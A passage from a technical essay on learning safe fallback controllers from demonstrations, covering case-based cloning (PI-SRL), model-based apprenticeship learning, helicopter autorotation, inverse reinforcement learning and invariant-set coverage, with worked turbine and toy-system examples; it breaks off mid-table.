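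Setting θ too high is unsafe because it labels unknown states as known. García and Fernández set it to the average distance between consecutive states while the teacher is in control. A state therefore counts as known if it lies within one average step of a stored state.

This rule can fail on the turbine. The eight states of the first turbine's rescue in the previous section, from fuel 0.80 and humming 1.95 down to fuel 0.45, have an average distance of about 0.83 between successive states. The second turbine, which started with humming of 2.05, is only 0.10 away from the first, so it counts as known. The clone would copy the successful rescue, and the turbine would still suffer damage. Fuel hardly affects the distance, since its whole range is only 0.95. Two turbines with the same humming, one at fuel 0.10 and the other at 0.90, would count as neighbours, although humming shrinks in one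 and grows in the other.

Rescaling the variables would help with the second problem. García and Fernández acknowledge that straight-line distance is unsuitable for many problems and restricted their experiments to tasks where it had already worked.

### How the clone learns

PI-SRL starts with an empty case base and repeats three operations at each time step:

1. Find the stored case nearest to the current state.
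2. If it lies within θ, perform its action and store nothing.
3. Otherwise, perform the action that the teacher chooses and store the state and action as a new case.

At first the teacher controls every step. As the case base fills, the clone takes over more and more of them.

The algorithm also limits the number of cases, since searching a large memory takes time. To estimate how many it needs, García and Fernández run the teacher m times and compare the later runs with the first, step by step. If s_0i is the i-th state of the first run and s_ji the i-th state of run j, the limit is

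η = n + Σ over i of ⌊ max over j of d(s_0i, s_ji) / θ ⌋

where n is the number of steps in the first run and the half-brackets mean rounding down. If some run strays 3.5 thresholds from the first at a given step, for example, that step adds three cases. In a deterministic system all runs from the same start are identical, so η = n and a single run is enough to reproduce the teacher's path. A fallback gets no such benefit from determinism, because it has to start from wherever the learner got into trouble.

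When the case base exceeds the limit, the algorithm deletes its least-used cases. García and Fernández admit that this may discard valuable rare experience, but it worked in their tasks. Deleting the least-used cases would be a poor rule for a fallback, whose most important cases are rare emergencies.

### Results in four tasks

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL in four simulations, all with some randomness.

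In the first task, a car moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle into a garage. The second is pole-balancing, in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. A run lasts up to 10,000 steps and fails if the pole leans by more than twelve degrees or the cart leaves its track. The third is a helicopter that must hover near a fixed point in wind for 6,000 steps. Its state has twelve variables and its action has four. The fourth, SIMBA, is a business game in which a company competes with five others for 52 rounds and fails if it goes bankrupt. In each round, the controller reads twelve figures about the company and makes ten decisions, such as the selling price and the advertising budget.

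They compared the clone with its teacher and with a simpler clone that stored every state and action from the teacher's runs. The scores below are average rewards per run, except for SIMBA, where they are profits in millions of euros:

| Task | Limit on cases | Teacher | PI-SRL clone | Clone storing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 207 | 4.75 | almost the same | similar |
| Pole-balancing | 12,572 | 9,292 | 9,230 | 8,055, with frequent failures |
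| Helicopter | 49,735 | −78,036 | −85,130 | far worse, with constant crashes |
| SIMBA | 513 | 5.24 | 4.02 | 3.98 |

In the parking task, the clone was making nearly all the decisions after 40 to 50 trials, and the car never hit anything during learning. Pole-balancing took about as long and also produced no failures. The helicopter clone flew somewhat less accurately than its teacher but didn't crash. In SIMBA, learning took about 25 runs, and the clone earned almost a quarter less profit than the teacher.

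A larger recording is not necessarily better, and the helicopter task is the clearest example. In informal experimentation, García and Fernández stored all 600,000 cases from 100 of the teacher's runs, and the resulting clone crashed continually. The PI-SRL clone had at most a twelfth as many cases.

### Why storing everything failed

According to García and Fernández, the simple clone fails because its actions differ slightly from the teacher's. These differences add up (compounding error) until the helicopter is far from any stored state, where the nearest case is a poor guide to the right action. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise reports that current robots can imitate with low error and still fail, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the robot meets.

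This explains why the simple clone failed, but PI-SRL makes copying errors too. The most likely reason it succeeded is that its clone was in control during much of the learning. When the clone's errors took the helicopter into an unknown state, the teacher corrected them and the algorithm stored the correction. The simple clone learned from 100 runs in which the teacher was always in control, so the recording contained only states that the teacher's flying had led to. Additional runs would mostly have added more of the same states.

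Like the simple clone, a fallback learned from one finished recording therefore has no teacher to correct it. The last column of the table is better evidence about such a fallback than the PI-SRL column. In that column, storing everything worked about as well as PI-SRL in parking and SIMBA, but not in pole-balancing or the helicopter task.

The length of the runs may explain much of this difference, since errors have less time to accumulate in short runs. A SIMBA run lasts 52 steps and the shortest possible drive to the garage takes about 42, while the other two tasks last for thousands of steps. This is encouraging for fallbacks because a rescue can also be short. For example, the first turbine's humming stopped growing after six steps. But the simple clones began their runs where the teacher had begun, and a rescue may begin somewhere the teacher never went.

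Even the PI-SRL clone's success depends partly on the teacher. García and Fernández report that by the end of learning the teacher rarely had to act in place of the clone. But in a helicopter run of 6,000 steps, a teacher who acts in only one per cent of them acts 60 times, and any of those actions could prevent a crash.

### More noise and more exploration

The parking clone had learned with random steering noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. When García and Fernández raised the noise to 0.3 without adding exploration, the car collided repeatedly, even though the teacher still took over in unknown states. With even more noise, it collided in every run.

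They do not report how the teacher alone would have driven in these conditions, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. Still, a clone's safe driving in one set of conditions is weak evidence that it will drive safely in another. This especially matters for a fallback, because when a fallback is needed, the machine is often behaving differently than it did in the recording.

The second stage of PI-SRL adds its own noise to the clone's actions to look for better ones, and falls back on the teacher in unknown states. It updates the case base only after runs that score close to the best one so far, and keeps a changed action only if it appears to increase the return. The standard deviation of this noise, σ, sets how much risk the algorithm takes.

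In the parking task, a σ of 0.0009 caused no collisions but hardly improved on the teacher. At 0.09, the algorithm found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle but averaged 78.8 collisions in 500 trials. Raising σ further led to more collisions and a lower reward. The trade-off was similar in the helicopter task, where the three lowest settings caused no crashes but all performed weakly.

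These collisions happened although a safe teacher was available throughout. PI-SRL calls the teacher when the current state is unknown, but a car in a known state next to a wall can hit the wall on the next step. Unlike the safety function in the turbine study, the algorithm does not check the action itself. As future work, García and Fernández suggest a mechanism for detecting known states that can lead directly to an accident.

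They also tried starting the second stage with worse clones. When the clone crashed the helicopter occasionally, the algorithm crashed more often at first but still learned a nearly optimal policy. When the clone crashed in almost every run, the algorithm improved a little and then got stuck. A learner can therefore recover from a moderately bad start if crashes during learning are acceptable. A fallback that stays fixed while the learner explores, like the one in the turbine study, cannot improve this way.

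### Learning from a single demonstration

Robotics researchers now mostly clone with large neural networks, but looking up the nearest recorded example remains competitive when demonstrations are scarce. Such lookup may also explain part of what the networks do. Park and Levine found that a clone's success on simulated tasks kept rising after it had begun to overfit, or fit its training examples at the expense of new ones. One of their hypotheses is that an overfitted network drifts less because it follows the nearest recorded stretch of motion more closely, though they have only indirect evidence for this so far.

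Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, compared retrieval with cloning in 3,450 trials on a real robot arm, using 1 to 50 demonstrations per task. Their retrieval method finds the most similar demonstration, moves the arm to the matching starting position and replays the recorded motion. With three demonstrations per task, it outperformed every cloning method they tried, even when those had 50. The trend suggests that a single large cloned network would eventually overtake retrieval with enough data.

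The replay does not correct deviations along the way, a weakness that *POIL* (2026), another paper on imitation from one demonstration, finds in this family of methods. Getting to the start of the recording is a greater obstacle to using the method as a fallback. Dreczkowski and colleagues can use a motion planner for this step because engineers already know how to move an arm through free space, but returning a turbine in trouble to a recorded state is the very problem the fallback would have to solve.

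*ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for a real robot arm given one demonstration per task. The tasks were reaching a target, inserting a plug into a cup and opening something by its handle. The arm relied only on camera images and started from varying positions, though the demonstration showed just one. The target was in the same place as in the demonstration for half of the tests, and the researchers moved it for the other half.

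Their method, ReGIL, first lets the arm practise. It finds the moment in the recording that best matches the latest camera images, performs the action recorded there and saves the runs that succeed. It then trains a network by reinforcement learning, with rewards for staying close to the recording. The results below are averages over the three tasks, with 20 trials of each:

| Method | Target in its original place | Target moved |
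|---|---|---|
| Cloning the one demonstration | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Cloning after practice, using the saved runs | 96.7% | 68.3% |
| ReGIL | 96.7% | 80.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the saved runs. The further gain from reinforcement learning, from 68.3 to 80.0 per cent, could be due to chance (p = 0.144). This suggests that plain cloning did worse here probably mainly because it had too few examples, which practice then supplied.

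The controller in the first row learned from the recording alone. It failed in more than a third of trials under the easier conditions, so it would be useless as a fallback. The controllers in the other two rows needed live practice, and full training took up to an hour. Practice on a turbine would require a fallback to be in place already.

*OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also combines one demonstration with practice, this time in simulation. It divides the recorded motion into segments, attaches each segment to an object and shifts the segment when the object moves. This alone succeeded in 67.3 per cent of trials on average over 15 tasks. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the timing and shape of the segments and raised the average to 92.7 per cent, after about 53,700 interactions with the simulator.

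The shift works because reaching for a cup is much the same motion wherever the cup stands. A turbine's states lack this symmetry because humming behaves differently at each fuel level, so a manoeuvre recorded at one level can't simply be shifted to another.

Demonstrations also tend to leave out the states where a fallback has to work. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, observe that demonstrations consist mostly of successes and cover unsafe states poorly. They use data from collisions to estimate which situations are dangerous, but copy actions only from successful runs. This method requires collisions, which are acceptable for a small robot or a simulator but not for a turbine.

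Oh and colleagues create the missing examples without collisions. A person demonstrates the task once and marks spheres around points on the path to show where the arm can move freely. The robot then moves from a later point on the path to a random point on the surface of a sphere, and the algorithm reverses the recording. The reversed recording is an example of how to return to the path from a place the teacher never visited. They report that this method has much higher success rates than clones trained only on human demonstrations, in tasks such as inserting a peg and opening a door.

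Of all these methods, this one comes closest to teaching a fallback policy what it needs to do, but it requires a system that can go back through its earlier states, which the turbine can't do. Raising the fuel from 0.50 to 0.70 in four steps multiplies any excess humming by about 2.4, and lowering it back to 0.50 multiplies that excess by another 1.7, leaving it about four times as strong as it was at the start.

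## Learning the dynamics or the teacher's aims, then planning

A clone can only repeat actions that the teacher took. Two other approaches use the recording to plan new actions. One estimates how the machine responds to each action, and the other estimates what the teacher was trying to achieve. Either could in principle find a quicker rescue than the teacher showed, or one from a state that the teacher never visited. But the plan depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which tends to be lowest in unfamiliar states, where a fallback is most often needed.

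### Planning on a model of the machine

Abbeel and Ng assume that engineers know everything about the task, including the rewards, except how the machine's state changes. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Record the teacher for a number of runs and calculate the average total reward.
2. Fit a model of the machine to all the runs recorded so far.
3. Find a policy that is nearly the best possible in the model.
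4. Run that policy on the real machine several times.
5. If its average total reward matches the teacher's, within a chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise, add the failed runs to the data and return to step 2.

If the machine has a finite number of states, the algorithm fits the model by counting how often each action led to each next state. If the states are continuous, it uses regression to fit x′ = Aφ(x) + Bu + noise, where x is the state, u the control settings, φ a fixed set of functions of the state, and A and B the matrices to be estimated.

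Control engineers already did something similar by hand. When a controller worked in simulation but failed on the real machine, they adjusted the simulator until it predicted the failure.

The teacher doesn't have to be good. According to Abbeel and Ng, the proof of their main theorem only requires the first model to be accurate for at least one good policy, so even bad demonstrations are enough if they pass through the right states. This is an advantage over cloning, because a clumsy pilot's flights still provide data on how a helicopter responds to its controls, while a clone would copy the clumsiness.

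### How far a model's score can be wrong

Abbeel and Ng use a result called the *Simulation Lemma* to calculate how far a policy's score in the model can differ from its score on the real machine. The score is the expected total reward over a run of H steps, with each reward between 0 and Rmax. The lemma has two conditions:

- There is a set of well-modelled state-action pairs. For each of them, the predicted probabilities of the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε. (The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the truth is 70/30 and the model predicts 60/40, it equals 0.1.)
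- On the real machine, the policy stays within this set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − η.

The two scores then differ by at most

H²εRmax + ηHRmax

For a run of 100 steps with rewards of at most 1, a modelling error of ε = 0.0001 makes the first term 100² × 0.0001 × 1 = 1. A 1 per cent chance of leaving the well-modelled set makes the second term 0.01 × 100 × 1 = 1. The model's score is therefore wrong by at most 2, while a perfect run earns about 100.

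A fallback needs more than a good average. The bound can also be written as HRmax × (Hε + η), where the part in brackets limits the probability that a real run and a simulated run diverge. Here it is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. It also limits the error in any predicted probability, so if the model predicts that a policy never crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as 2 per cent. Short rescues are easier to predict, since over 10 steps ε could be ten times as large for the same value of Hε.

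### Why accuracy on the teacher's path is not enough

The second condition depends on the policy. A long enough recording makes the model accurate wherever the teacher often goes, so the teacher's policy rarely leaves the well-modelled set and its score is reliable. Another policy may leave the set on its first step, in which case η is close to 1 and the bound allows an error as large as the whole reward.

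This approach can fail badly on the simulated turbine. Suppose the teacher starts from zero and never raises the fuel above 0.50. Humming then always equals one fifth of the fuel level, so a program that fits a straight line to the recording will find h′ = f′/5. This line fits the teacher's data exactly and gives the teacher's policy the correct score.

A planner that maximizes reward in this model will raise the fuel to 0.95, where the model predicts a reward of 3.61 at every step, compared with 1.00 at a fuel level of 0.50. In BurnSim itself, humming builds up when the fuel is above 0.50. If the planner starts from f = 0.50 and raises the fuel at every step until it reaches 0.95, the eleventh step earns about −2.1, which is below the damage threshold of −1. Maximizing the worst predicted reward wouldn't prevent this, because the model doesn't predict any low rewards.

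Hans and colleagues ruled out every action that the teacher had not tried. This prevents the mistake, but it also rules out any rescue that needs an untried action.

The helicopter project had the same problem on real aircraft. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, report that their basic model simulated flight well when the helicopter was nearly level, but its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to 3g (three times the acceleration due to gravity) during some aerobatic manoeuvres. They blame this largely on variables the model left out, such as the airflow around the helicopter. They used demonstrations of each manoeuvre to correct the model along that flight path.

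### Failed policies run on the real machine

Abbeel and Ng prove that, with high probability, their algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds with a policy about as good as the teacher's. Their proof starts from the fact that the planner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it chooses must score at least about as well in the model. If that policy then does clearly worse than the teacher on the real machine, its score in the model must have been too high, because the model's score for the teacher is accurate. By the Simulation Lemma, the failed policy must have had a real chance of reaching badly modelled state-action pairs. Its runs therefore provide data on those pairs, and this can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate on all the pairs that matter.

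They also show that the extra data can't make the model's score for the teacher inaccurate. For the continuous systems, they prove that this holds even if an adversary picks the situations in which the extra data are collected.

The algorithm has no explicit exploration step, but the proof relies on failed policies reaching states where the model is wrong, so the machine in effect explores by accident. The theorem does not limit what happens to the machine in those states, because a crash counts only as a run with a low total reward.

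Abbeel and Ng nevertheless believe that their method is much safer than deliberate exploration, because policies designed to do well "tend to be more benign". Their evidence is that none of the many dozens of such policies they had flown ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth, as the pilot did when the rotor head broke. This evidence is useful because it covers the one cause of damage they had seen, but it comes from one kind of machine, and they don't report how often those policies failed in other ways. The turbine planner in the example above was also designed to do well, so that aim doesn't guarantee safety.

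The number of rounds and demonstrations is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, but it can still be very large. A system with 7,000 states and 3 actions is about the size of the turbine's table. If runs last 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the final policy must fall short of the teacher by at most 10 with 95 per cent confidence, the number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng prove sufficient is more than 10²⁴. Far fewer would do in practice, because the formula has to cover the worst possible system of that size. However, an engineer can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular recording is long enough.

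The theorem also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters describes the machine correctly. Abbeel and colleagues consider this highly unlikely for their helicopters, but the procedure worked anyway. On the first autonomous attempt at a long aerobatic routine, the helicopter's typical distance from its target path was 3.29 metres. After they added flight data to the model, that distance fell to 1.75 metres.

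A blog post about the 2005 paper, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, raises the separate concern that Step 3 finds an approximate policy for an approximate model, which goes against the general machine learning principle of avoiding approximating twice. The planner may also amplify the model's errors, because it searches for high predicted rewards and so tends to find the places where the model overestimates them.

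### Landing a helicopter without its engine

The same project also automated *autorotation*, an emergency manoeuvre that lets a skilled pilot land a helicopter after its engine fails. As the helicopter descends, air flowing up through the blades keeps the main rotor turning, and the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to land softly. If the rotor slows too much on the way down, the pilot loses control. In *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2008) presented what they describe as the first controller to do this without a human pilot, on a radio-controlled helicopter. The 2010 article gives the details.

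An expert pilot flew ten minutes of autorotations. He also flew ten minutes of sweeps for each control with the engine running, moving the control through its normal range. The sweeps were necessary because large control movements during an autorotation would slow the rotor and could make the helicopter impossible to control.

The model has six equations that predict how the helicopter accelerates and turns, and a seventh that predicts the rotor speed. Because the equations multiply the effect of the controls by the rotor speed, data from powered flight, with the rotor at about 1,700 revolutions per minute, could also be used to predict how the controls would work at the lower rotor speeds of an autorotation. Only the rotor-speed equation needed data from autorotations. A clone could not have used the sweeps, because none of them showed what to do after an engine failure.

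The model did not cover conditions near the ground, where the air behaves differently and large test movements are too dangerous. The researchers added a simple height correction for these conditions, estimated from flight data.

In the *glide*, the controller aims for a rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute, a forward speed of 8 metres per second and a descent rate of 5 metres per second. At 9 metres above the ground, it begins the *flare*, which slows the helicopter almost to a standstill. At half a metre, the controller tries to hold the helicopter level and still, and the helicopter sinks to the ground as the rotor loses speed.

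For the flare, the researchers took the pilot's best demonstration and slowed it down so that it ended with no forward speed. The pilot could judge his height better than the computer could, so he preferred to come in fast and convert the forward speed into rotor speed at the last moment. The computer could measure rotor speed better than the pilot could, so it didn't need as much forward speed. Copying the pilot exactly would therefore not have given the computer its safest landing.

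The project's controller was a version of the *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard method in control engineering. It penalises the square of each deviation from the target path and approximates the model as linear near that path. It then works backwards from the end to calculate how strongly to correct each deviation at each moment. Unlike a replayed recording, it can therefore bring the helicopter back to the path after a gust of wind.

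The researchers tested the controller 25 times, and the helicopter landed gently and undamaged every time. This is strong evidence that the method works, but 25 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Every test also began the same way, with a hover, two seconds of forward flight and then a switch to idle. An engine failure in the middle of a roll would be a harder test.

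Throughout this work, a safety pilot served as the helicopter's fallback. The computer's commands reached the helicopter only while he held down a switch on the transmitter, so he could take over by letting go.

### Working out what the teacher was trying to do

In their aerobatics work, Abbeel and colleagues also had to deal with the pilot's mistakes. They recorded about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre and usually kept the best five or so. Their algorithm treats each demonstration as an imperfect copy of a single intended path, flown at a slightly different pace. It alternates between lining up the demonstrations in time and estimating the intended path. The loops on the estimated path were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, and he agreed that the computer performed the manoeuvres better than he had in the demonstrations.

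This works because the pilot made different mistakes each time. With only one recording, the algorithm could not distinguish mistakes from what the pilot intended.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that explains the teacher's behaviour, instead of a path. Abbeel and Ng published an influential method in 2004, now usually called feature matching. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, summarise it. The designer first chooses some features f(s) of a state, such as its distance from an obstacle, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

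R(s) = w · f(s)

The weights w are unknown, but the vector w has length at most 1. Each policy has *feature expectations* μ, the average discounted totals of the features it collects. The policy's expected return is w · μ.

The algorithm estimates the teacher's feature expectations from the recordings and starts with a random policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the teacher beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin. It then calculates the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin is smaller than a chosen ε.

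If a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the teacher's, its return is within ε of the teacher's for all permitted weights, including the true ones, so the method doesn't have to find the true weights.

This guarantee has limits for a fallback policy. Feature matching assumes the designer already knows how the machine responds to actions, so it would need a model like the one in the previous approach. The guarantee also applies only to runs that start where the teacher's runs started.

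The most serious gap is that feature expectations are averages. Suppose the only feature in the icy car park is the distance from the wall at the end of the run, and the teacher always stops 5 metres away. A policy that stops 10 metres away half the time and hits the wall the other half also averages 5 metres. The designer could add a feature for crashes, but only for the kinds of crash he has thought of.

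### One recording, many explanations

Even with well-chosen features, the teacher's behaviour usually fits more than one set of aims. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good.

More sensible explanations can also conflict. Suppose a driver in the car park is going at 4 m/s with 30 metres left, brakes as hard as he can and stops 24 metres from the wall. He may want to keep away from the wall or to stop as soon as possible, and both aims explain every action in the recording. But if the car is at a standstill with its bumper against the wall and has a reverse gear, a fallback that has learned to keep away from the wall will back up, while one that has learned to stop will stay where it is, in a critical state.

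More recordings help identify the teacher's aim only if they include situations in which the possible aims lead to different actions, so more recordings of the same stop would not help.

A related approach, *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, takes the rewards as known and tries to infer the limits the teacher was respecting. If a turbine operator could earn more reward by adding fuel but never goes above 0.80, there may be a constraint. It could forbid any fuel level above 0.80, humming above a certain level, or only the combination of high fuel and high humming.

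Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. The usual solution is to look for the smallest such set. This makes sense when the learner should have as much freedom as possible, but it is less cautious, and a missing constraint is much more dangerous in a fallback policy than an unnecessary one.

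These methods also assume that the teacher maximizes reward within the constraints. A teacher demonstrating a fallback policy may be safe but far from optimal, so the algorithm could mistake ordinary slowness for a constraint.

### Planning for the least favourable reward

*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) deals with the ambiguity by keeping all the reward functions that fit the demonstrations and choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

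For example, suppose a teacher always drives on the road, where each step has a penalty of 1. The penalty for a step on the grass is unknown, but the recordings are compatible with anything from 0 to 10. The road takes eight steps and the short cut across the grass takes three. In the worst case the short cut has a total penalty of 30, so the car takes the road, which has a total penalty of 8.

Here the rewards are uncertain, and the planner searches for the least favourable reward function. This differs from the worst-reward planning in the turbine study, where Hans and colleagues had recorded the rewards and looked for the lowest one along a run.

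The difference is useful for a fallback. If the car is already on the grass, two steps from the road on one side and five on the other, the worst cases are 20 and 50, so the car takes the shorter way back. Unlike worst-reward planning, this criterion includes an incentive to return to known states, provided that unfamiliar states might be bad. It still needs a model to find the way back, and the model is least reliable in unfamiliar states.

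The paper gives two methods for the calculation. One is exact and uses ellipsoids. The other is similar to "follow the perturbed leader", an algorithm that adds random noise to past results before picking the best option. In experiments on discrete and continuous problems, the trained agent avoided states that might be harmful and imitated the expert elsewhere. This protection depends on the true reward being among those considered. If the designer leaves out the possibility that driving on grass carries a large penalty, the car will take the short cut across it.

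### Checking the policy against a safety rule

Zhou and Li instead require the designer to state what is unsafe. Their example is an 8-by-8 grid in which some cells are unsafe. An agent travels from one corner to the opposite one, moving at random 20 per cent of the time.

The expert follows the best policy for the true rewards. All of the 10,000 demonstrations reach the goal without touching an unsafe cell. Feature matching learned from them that the goal was valuable, but it treated the unsafe cells much like their neighbours. The resulting policy was far more dangerous than the expert's:

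| Policy | Chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps |
|---|---|
| Expert | 24.6% |
| Feature matching | 82.6% |
| Zhou and Li's method, limit set at 20% | 19.0% |
| Zhou and Li's method, limit set at 5% | 4.2% |

In 10,000 ordinary runs of 64 steps, the expert would have entered an unsafe cell in about 2,460. The demonstrations must therefore have left out the bad runs or ended before anything went wrong, so anyone who saw only the recordings would have thought the expert was perfectly safe. Plant logs could give the same false impression if the operators kept only the successful runs.

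Zhou and Li's method adds a *model checker*, a program that calculates the exact probability that a policy will do something unsafe. The designer sets a limit on that probability in a formal language, for example at most a 5 per cent chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. If a policy exceeds the limit, the checker produces a counterexample, a set of unsafe runs whose combined probability is above the limit. The learner then looks for reward weights that bring its policy close to the expert's behaviour and keep it away from the runs in the counterexamples. The checker supplies the bad examples missing from the demonstrations, so nobody has to cause an accident to provide them.

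Zhou and Li's method needs a correct model of the system and a complete list of unsafe states. A designer who has both could skip the demonstrations and calculate the policy with the lowest probability of entering an unsafe state. Zhou and Li mention this as a standard problem with known solutions. Their method is more useful when the learner should also act like the expert. A fallback only has to be safe, so the direct calculation seems better.

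### Rewarding a return to familiar states

Papadopoulos and Vouros don't require a list of unsafe states, and they don't try to recover the teacher's constraints. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability p that a state belongs among those the teacher visited. It then scores each step as

p × (task reward) + (1 − p) × (safety penalty)

so the agent earns the normal reward in familiar states and pays a penalty in unfamiliar ones.

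They designed this as an alternative to judging a whole run at once. An earlier method multiplies together each step's estimated probability of being safe. Even if every step has a probability of 0.99, a run of 100 steps scores only 0.37, and a single step at 0.01 brings any run's score below 0.01. After such a step, the agent has almost nothing to gain by returning to safety.

Step-by-step scores reward the agent for returning to known states, as a fallback's objective should. Suppose each familiar step scores 1 and each unfamiliar step scores −1. In a ten-step run that starts in unfamiliar territory, an agent that gets back after two steps scores −2 + 8 = 6, while one that never gets back scores −10.

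A large task reward could still lead the agent into unfamiliar states. SafeQIL therefore finds the demonstrated state closest to each unfamiliar one and penalises any estimated value higher than that of the teacher's action in the demonstrated state. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that unfamiliar actions are never worth more than the teacher's if the safety judgement is a strict yes or no. The proof does not cover judgements expressed as probabilities, so the algorithm only pushes the values in that direction. Papadopoulos and Vouros also report that SafeQIL has advantages over other constraint-inference methods on a set of benchmark tasks.

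The classifier measures whether a state is familiar, not whether it is safe, so it could confuse the two turbines from the earlier example, as PI-SRL's distance threshold could.

SafeQIL also learns from the agent's own runs, including steps in unfamiliar states. Training in a simulator would keep these runs from damaging a real turbine, but the simulator would have to be accurate in states outside the demonstrations, where a model fitted to the teacher's recording may be badly wrong.

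## Which states the demonstration must cover

Every recording covers only part of what a machine can do. Whether that part is enough depends on where the fallback must start and on what the engineers assume about the machine and the teacher.

A very small machine is enough to show this. Its state is a single number x, which is safe between −1 and 1, and at each step

x′ = 1.2x + u

where u is the action. If nobody controls it, x grows by 20 per cent per step until the machine leaves the safe range. The teacher always applies u = −0.7x, which gives x′ = 0.5x and halves the deviation at every step. One recording that starts from x = 1 therefore visits 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, with actions −0.7, −0.35, −0.175 and so on.

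### Replaying the recording

The demonstration needs to cover the fewest states when the machine is deterministic and starts exactly on the recorded path. The fallback can then replay the recorded actions from that point, and the machine will repeat what it did before, so the demonstration doesn't have to include any other states.

Replay tolerates almost no error on this machine. If x is 0.51 and the fallback replays the actions for 0.5, the extra 0.01 grows by 20 per cent at each step, and the machine leaves the safe range at step 26.

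The recording also has to end somewhere the machine can stay. Suppose the recording contains ten actions, the last taken at about x = 0.002, and the fallback always copies the action of the nearest recorded state. Starting from x = 1, the fallback follows the teacher's path exactly for ten steps and reaches 0.001. The action recorded at 0.002 is slightly too strong there and pushes x below zero. The teacher never visited a negative state, so the fallback keeps pushing in the wrong direction, and the machine leaves the safe range at step 39.

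The fallback fails sooner from x = −0.3. The nearest recorded state is again the smallest one, so the fallback applies almost no control. The machine drifts through −0.36, −0.44 and −0.52 and leaves the safe range at step 7.

Now suppose the engineers train a fallback on the same ten recorded pairs as the one that failed, but assume that the teacher's action is a fixed multiple of x. Any one of the pairs gives the multiple, −0.7. At x = −0.3 this fallback applies +0.21, which brings x to −0.15, and its action is right in every other state too.

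### A region the fallback never leaves

Disturbances push a real machine off any recorded path, so the fallback needs an *invariant set*, a set of states that a given policy never leaves once inside. If the recording covers an invariant set for the fallback policy, the fallback always has a suitable recorded action.

In control theory, a set is *control-invariant* if every state in it has at least one action that keeps the machine inside. This is a weaker property, because the fallback may not choose that action.

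García and Fernández include the stronger property in their definition of a safe clone. From any known state, the clone must reach only known states, so the set of known states must be invariant under the clone's policy. No known state may be an error state, meaning one in which the run ends with damage. García and Fernández assume this condition holds, and their algorithm doesn't check it.

The ten-step recording fails this condition even without disturbances. The paper's threshold for a known state is the average distance between successive states, about 0.1 here. The state 0.59 is known because it lies within 0.1 of the recorded state 0.5. From there, the clone applies −0.35 and reaches 0.358. The nearest recorded state, 0.25, is 0.108 away, so the clone has gone from a known state to an unknown one in a single step.

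More recordings can fix this. Suppose that the recorded states lie δ apart on both sides of zero, and that at every step a disturbance d adds up to w in either direction. A state x in the covered region is then at most δ/2 from its nearest recorded state s. The clone applies −0.7s, so

x′ = 1.2x − 0.7s + d = 0.5x + 0.7(x − s) + d

Let the covered region reach a distance r on either side of zero. The first term is then at most 0.5r, the copying error adds at most 0.35δ and the disturbance at most w. The machine stays inside if 0.5r + 0.35δ + w is no more than r, which means

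r ≥ 2w + 0.7δ

With w = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the covered radius must be at least 0.27. Denser recordings shrink the δ term but not the w term. If disturbances can reach 0.5, the w term alone takes up the whole safe range, and no amount of data from this teacher makes the clone safe. A quicker teacher would help more than denser recordings. For a teacher who applies u = −1.2x, the same calculation gives r ≥ w + 0.6δ.

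Once the teacher has settled, it never strays further than 2w from zero, even under the worst disturbances. The clone needs recorded states out to 2w + 0.2δ. Logs of steady running, however long, therefore can't supply the outermost states, which have to come from runs that started further out.

### Where a rescue starts

A machine that has settled inside an invariant set around its resting point stays in that set. But a fallback policy for an exploring learner has to work from whatever state the learner is in when it needs help, often a critical state.

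Suppose u must lie between −0.7 and 0.7. Then every safe-range state further than 0.25 from zero is critical, because a full push in the wrong direction takes the machine out of range in one step. A careful teacher who starts at 0.2 and settles never enters a critical state. In every critical state on the positive side, a clone of this teacher copies the action recorded at 0.2, which is −0.14. This push slowly brings the machine back from 0.5, but it is too weak above 0.7. From 0.8, the machine drifts outward and leaves the safe range at step 7, although a full push of −0.7 would have brought it to 0.26 in one step.

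The fallback needs data for the states that a permitted exploring action can reach and for all the states on the way back. If the recording doesn't include some of these, the safety function has to keep the learner away from them, which limits exploration. The fallback doesn't need data for supercritical states, since no action there can prevent failure.

The missing states are difficult to get from a careful teacher, who avoids them. For one group of methods, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) instead collects demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. These show where violations happen and how the robot moves nearby, and the robot learns from them when to stop pursuing its task and recover. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) deliberately disturbs the expert, which assumes access to the system's dynamics, for example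 through a simulator.

### The same recording under different assumptions

"Coverage" describes a recording together with a set of assumptions. For the recording from x = 1, with u limited to between −0.7 and 0.7, the differences are large:

| What the engineers assume | Starting states that the recording covers |
|---|---|
| The machine repeats itself exactly | The recorded states, for as long as the recording lasts |
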